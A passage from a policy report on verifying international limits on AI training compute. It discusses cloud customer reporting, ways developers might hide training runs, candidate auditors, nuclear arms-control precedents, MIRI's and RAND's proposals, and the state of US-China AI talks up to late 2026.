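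Disguising a training job would not help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the arithmetic and traffic that training requires. Training at several providers at once would also be conspicuous. In the earlier DeepSeek v3 example, sites that shared changes only every 100 steps would still exchange about 13 petabytes, or 13 million gigabytes, while a normal training run sends almost nothing out of the data centre. Seferis and Fist therefore think the method could fail only if the sites trained almost independently, perhaps by building separate parts of a model and combining them at the end.

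Seferis and Fist make a theoretical case and did not test the method on real cloud records. They seem too optimistic about the number of providers, because they count only those that could host a whole frontier run. A customer who splits the job can also use much smaller providers, and by the estimate quoted earlier there are several hundred data centres above 10 MW.

The method also depends heavily on knowing who the customer is, since regulators add up jobs by customer identifier. Suppose ten shell companies each ran a tenth of the job at a different provider, one after another. Each stage would take 10²⁵ operations, ten times the flagging limit, so regulators would see ten suspicious jobs, but under ten different names. Little traffic would connect the jobs, because the developer would move only one copy of the model at each handover, about 1.3 terabytes for DeepSeek v3 at two bytes per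 weight. Auditors would have to link the companies through their beneficial owners or inspect each flagged job separately.

Better algorithms also weaken the limits. To make a run of 10²⁶ operations take at least three years, regulators would have to flag anyone using more than about 2,600 H100s. Seferis and Fist assume that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If it falls sixfold instead, a developer could wait a year and then reach the same capability on 2,600 chips in six months. The total of 18 months is just within the time they assume a developer would accept. They recommend revising the limits regularly, and once a year may not be often enough.

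Training across distant sites has also advanced since the cited experiments, which used models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers. Google later tested a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. Frontier models are much larger, but regulators should expect the traffic they look for to keep falling.

### Which governments could demand the records

A government can usually make rules for any data centre on its territory. International law also lets it regulate its own companies abroad, so the nationality of a data centre's operator matters. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total:

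| | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US operators | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese operators | 8% | 5% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

Other domestic and foreign companies operate the rest. US companies operate 27% of the projects that reportedly involve AI, and these account for 56% of the value of such projects. The Chinese figures are probably too low because little information is public.

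The United States could therefore require companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to report on large customers at both their domestic and foreign sites. If US companies operate 48% of the AI computing power outside the United States, American reporting rules could cover about 85% of the world total, up from the 72% that Epoch AI places on US soil. This estimate is rough because the 48% refers to investment in data centres of all kinds.

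The 48% figure is uncertain. Richardson and colleagues used investment as a proxy for computing power and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. If US companies ran every project without an identified operator, their share would be 84%. Host governments may already know who runs those projects, but an international auditor might not, so a chip-owner directory should list each site's operator as well as the owner of the chips.

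The November 2026 rule applies to the chips, whatever the operator's nationality, so a German or Japanese operator with Nvidia chips has to comply just as an American one does. A data centre that uses only Huawei's chips would presumably be outside the rule's scope, so auditors would need the Chinese government to require equivalent records.

### Objections to collecting the records

Customer records can reveal what a person or company is working on. Seferis and Fist propose to reduce this exposure by reporting only large jobs, using customer identifiers instead of names, and leaving out code and data. At their suggested threshold, few private individuals would appear in a report. But every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same customer so that regulators could add up that customer's jobs across providers. Somebody would have to keep and protect the list that connects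 identifiers to names.

Companies have another reason to object, because a sudden increase in rented chips could reveal to a competitor that a new model was coming. Google and Microsoft both rent out chips and develop AI, so it seems unwise for providers to share customer information directly with one another, which is one option Seferis and Fist suggest. A central body could instead receive the reports and tell providers only which jobs to examine. The US rule creates a similar problem by having chip sellers collect information about their buyers' customers. Data centres could protect their customer lists from suppliers by sending this information straight to the government.

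The dispute over the rule's foreign reach is more difficult. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule binds data-centre operators outside the United States, even those that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has the authority for all of this. The bureau had advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it such authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law.

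The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal argument is that it regulates the chips, which remain under US export law after they leave the country. The bureau also says its 2023 rules already required a licence in some cases, such as when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

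Other governments may object regardless of what American courts decide. India and the European Commission have promoted domestic data centres partly to keep control over them, and Richardson and colleagues point out that a local data centre run by a foreign company may not provide that control. An agreement could avoid much of this conflict if each member required every provider on its territory to keep the same records. The agreement would then also cover data centres in the United States, which the American rule leaves out.

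## Who would carry out the audit and what states would have to accept

Somebody would have to keep the registers of machines, chips, owners and users, and check that the entries are true. Four kinds of auditor could do this work. Each would need different access, and each would leave some governments unconvinced:

| Auditor | Access needed | Who might not believe the result |
|---|---|---|
| An international inspectorate | Fabs, packaging plants and data centres in every member state | The United States and China, unless they could also check for themselves |
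| Two rivals inspecting each other | Each other's sites, plus factories in third countries | Other states, which would not see the evidence |
| A group of producer states | Records of their own companies | China, and buyers who suspect a commercial motive |
| Intelligence agencies working alone | None that the other side grants | The accused state, and anyone who cannot see the secret evidence |

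### Four possible auditors

The usual model for an international inspectorate is the IAEA. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI. There are a similar number of data centres above 10 MW, several hundred, and a few hundred inspectors might be enough for chips too. An inspectorate would also give smaller states a share in the results. But it would depend on tips from governments with spies, and an accused state could dismiss a rival's tip as fabricated.

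The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could stay at the gates of certain former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the plant. Both countries built their own missiles, so the two governments controlled all the relevant factories. The United States gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan, so an arrangement between only the United States and China would miss the main source unless Taiwan let Chinese inspectors in. Chips are also much smaller than missiles. One lorry could probably carry 29,000 of them, so inspectors at the gate would have to look inside every vehicle.

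A group of producer states could start with its own companies' records and would not need China's permission. Such a group has begun to form. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, promising to work together against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Beijing would hardly accept this group's records as proof that American companies were keeping to a limit.

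Intelligence agencies can start monitoring without any agreement. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that US agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing unilaterally. Some early arms treaties relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to count missiles. Satellites are less useful for AI, because they can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of a state's computing and power infrastructure, but that checking compliance with rules about computation requires the other state's cooperation. An agency may also be unable to publish its best evidence without exposing the source.

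An agreement could combine several of these auditors. Under MIRI's draft, a central technical body would keep the register and coordinate inspections. The United States and China would each also run their own verification effort and receive everything the body learned. This seems the most realistic arrangement for two governments that distrust each other. Other members would have to trust the technical body, since they would not automatically see the same information.

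### The nuclear record

Baker reviewed how three kinds of nuclear agreement were verified: those that stop states from acquiring weapons, those that limited the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while under IAEA inspection, because the inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared.

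After Iraq, governments greatly strengthened the system. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can accept on top of ordinary inspections. States that accept it also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as buildings next to their nuclear plants. The IAEA can then visit a suspect site with less political difficulty, and its inspectors can interview workers there.

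Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union also became stricter in stages. SALT I, signed in 1972, had no on-site inspections. The INF Treaty introduced them for intermediate-range missiles, and START I later extended them to long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

The record of the stronger systems is encouraging but limited. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the systems detected. If there were three, a system that caught only half of all violations would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three. The count also excludes any violations that went undetected.

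Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will. But governments would have less time to learn from a failure than they had with Iraq's nuclear programme, because a frontier training run can finish in 100 days, while a nuclear programme usually takes years. The first version of an agreement should therefore include the right to visit undeclared sites, even if auditors seldom use it.

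Declared chips should be easier to account for than declared plutonium because, unlike much nuclear material, they are separate items with identifiers. Hidden chips will probably be harder to find than a hidden enrichment plant, since they give off no particles that inspectors could detect. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs for a given capability, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year.

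Baker notes that states may also be less willing to accept the cost because most of them give AI security a fairly low priority. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear non-proliferation or lower.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is the most detailed published text for an agreement of this kind. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law, and require approval for those above 10²².

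Article V covers existing chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. MIRI chose 16 because few individuals own that many (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) and because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even using fast 8-bit arithmetic. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but might have to move small clusters into larger buildings.

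Each state would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register listing every chip's type, location and, where available, serial number. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would normally require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the body had certified their destruction.

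Article VI covers new chips. Monitoring would start with the production of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory and continue through packaging, sale and installation in a declared facility. Any factory that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The two leading governments could also cap the world's annual production so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

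The draft's training limit is so low that it would be hard to verify by counting chips. About 290 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, and they would be roughly one in 76,000 of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents. A comparison of chips made with chips declared is unlikely to be that precise. MIRI expects clusters of 10,000 H100s to be fairly easy to find, is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and thinks those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The draft's verification would therefore work best against clusters much larger than the smallest ones that could break its rules.

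### Checks that do not depend on the chip count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Each could provide evidence if another failed:

| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of what each chip computed | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
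| Taps on the links between chips | A comparison of network traffic with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis methods are still unproven |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden sites or false records | Insiders may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
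| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other states can't easily check it |

The three technical layers need more research, and RAND expects that owners could get around them until that research is done. A tap or power meter also monitors only the site where it is installed. The last three layers, which depend on people, could start much sooner and could reveal a chip that was never in any factory record. The secret EUV project in Shenzhen, for example, became public mainly because two people who knew about it talked to reporters.

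Whistleblowers add more to an audit when more people know the secret. Suppose 200 people know enough about a hidden cluster to report it, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so during the project. The chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If the government chose its staff carefully and reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would drop to 18%.

MIRI's draft tries to raise these chances by protecting informants. Confidentiality contracts could not stop someone from reporting, members would have to offer asylum to informants and their families, and retaliation would break the agreement. Nuclear inspections have no comparable international protection for informants. But a Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret military project to a foreign inspector would still take an enormous personal risk, and asylum would help only those who could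 leave the country.

Interviews are easier to arrange but also easier for a state to control. The draft lets the home state oversee interviews with its AI researchers to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. This protection is reasonable, but researchers are unlikely to confess to a secret project in front of their own government. Interviewers might learn more by asking many people separately about routine matters such as deliveries or shifts, because a false story is harder to keep consistent in small details. RAND says better lie detection might help but warns that governments could abuse it.

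### Trade secrets and military sites

Auditors in a fab could learn yields and process details that TSMC would not want Samsung to have. In a data centre they might get close to model weights, and at a military site to state secrets. Information that convinces a rival that a state is complying may also help the rival spy on it or attack it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and treat it as the central political challenge for some agreements.

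States have accepted similar exposure before. Baker points out that nearly all of them disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapons bases. Under START I, they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. A chip register could also have a classified part that only the inspectors and the two leading governments could read.

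MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. This would make the agreement more acceptable to armed forces, but would also give a government a reason to classify any building where it wanted to hide chips. Access rules could instead depend on what inspectors needed to know. Inspectors could count the chips in a military data centre and read their identifiers without access to the data on them.

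Checking what the chips compute is harder. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would install monitoring hardware in data centres and send its readings to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. Software there could test whether the owner had followed the rules without showing the underlying data to the other side.

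### Unequal burdens

Chip audits would place the greatest burden on a few places. Taiwan and South Korea would have inspectors in their most valuable factories, while countries that only bought chips would have them in their data centres. Producers might fear losing business secrets to competitors, and buyers might fear that producers would withhold chips to win concessions. Under MIRI's draft, the members of the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would share the costs of the central body, but the draft does not set out compensation for factories that lose production time.

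The draft would also give those two governments much more power than anyone else. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to a buyer in the same country, would need the council's approval. An American fab would need China's consent to buy a new scanner from ASML, as SMIC would need the consent of the United States.

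Taiwan is the hardest case. Beijing would object to it joining as a state, but if it stayed outside the agreement, its requests for chips or equipment would be refused by default. MIRI points to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's fabs, but it would have to settle whether Beijing could block TSMC's purchases of new machines. Taiwan would surely resist giving Beijing that power.

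For buyers, the main benefit of joining is access to AI chips. Sales to members would normally go through, and members could keep using their chips under supervision. This is a strong incentive for states with no chip industry, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own.

### China's own production

Foreign suppliers' records contain little about the chips that SMIC makes, so the United States would not accept an audit that depended on those records. China would have to admit inspectors to its fabs, memory plants and packaging plants on the same terms as Taiwan and South Korea. Under MIRI's draft, any plant that refused inspectors would have to stop making AI chips. Either way, China could still have a secret fab, so auditors would have to search for one using equipment records and intelligence.

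In return, the United States could offer narrower export rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that governments might replace broad export bans with such rules if they could verify how exported chips were used. This would give China better chips and American companies more sales.

This offer may be losing its value. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they could buy under licence, as they tried to build up domestic supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also thought Chinese companies were probably many years behind. If so, access to the newest chips could still be attractive, but Washington is not currently offering it.

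### The register as a tool of coercion

A register of every large cluster would also be a list of targets. MIRI argues in its draft that concentrating chips in fewer places would make them easier to disable if a state broke the agreement, and it lists remote deactivation among the possible monitoring features. The draft's article on "Protective Actions" would allow sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against AI facilities.

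These powers could be misused against a state that had done nothing wrong. The council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, while a smaller state could not. Governments might also use the register to monitor domestic companies or researchers they disliked. MIRI concedes that its plan could enable authoritarian abuse but considers this danger smaller than that of a private company or government controlling a superintelligence. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near will find this argument much less persuasive.

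RAND's proposal would usefully require several parties to approve any enforcement action through the monitoring system. An agreement could go further and leave out remote shutdown. Without it, the system would be less useful for stopping a violation in progress, but states would probably be more willing to join. Auditors need to know where chips are and who holds them, but they don't need the power to turn them off.

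### What should follow an ambiguous finding

Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose one country in 50 has diverted enough chips for a frontier run, and that the yearly balance detects such a diversion 95% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the balance raises an alarm about a country, the chance that the country has cheated is only about 28%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 88%.

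If auditors find a gap in the records, they should first ask the government about it. They could name the missing chips and ask to see them. Under MIRI's draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. If auditors suspect a particular building, it would be better to inspect it before asking, because five days' warning might be enough time to remove the chips.

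The draft provides for challenge inspections. The state would have to give access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A cluster of 4,800 chips, at eight per server, would fill 600 servers, which would be hard to remove unnoticed in a day.

However, the council could order an inspection only by consensus, which is a serious flaw because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the accused state cannot vote. An AI agreement should copy this safer rule too.

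The draft would also limit each state to 20 challenge inspections a year. In the earlier example with four signals, about 63 sites had both high power use and unusual cooling, and three of them had hidden clusters. Inspecting 20 of those 63 sites at random would give a 69% chance of finding at least one cluster. If many ordinary sites shared both signals and the list grew to about 500, the chance would fall to 11%. Inspectors would need better evidence from suppliers or insiders before using their visits.

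Refusing an inspection needs a clear consequence, since a guilty state might rather argue about procedure than be inspected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation and presume that the state was hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. If an inspection was inconclusive, the council could require extra monitoring for a fixed period. Sanctions should require evidence from more than one source, and a statistical gap alone should never justify an attack.

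### How far the United States and China have gone

Neither the US nor China had published any terms for inspecting chips, fabs or data centres by early December 2026. Their talks have concentrated on AI incidents. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Bessent proposed a system in September for the two countries to warn each other about such incidents, but that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

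Days later, at a summit in Washington, presidents Trump and Xi established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions chips or verification. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), while Xi called for it to remain under human control.

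The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, VOA reported. Bessent planned to discuss it at the next meeting, in Shenzhen, along with safety protocols and standards for testing advanced models. The earlier talks had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Just before the trip, the United States issued its new rule on renting chips abroad.

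According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A chip audit would do little to verify that promise because it can't show who gives an order.

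MIRI's draft describes a possible path from talks like these to a full agreement. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration and begin research on verification. They would then open secure channels and exchange confidential lists of data centres, and only later negotiate limits and test inspections. On this path, they have so far agreed on a channel but have not exchanged any lists.

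IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, and building a fully verifiable data centre where engineers could test them. Both would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on a limit. The report also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage. If the United States followed all of this advice, it would be asking China to help design inspections while making it harder for Chinese companies to obtain the chips that inspectors would count.
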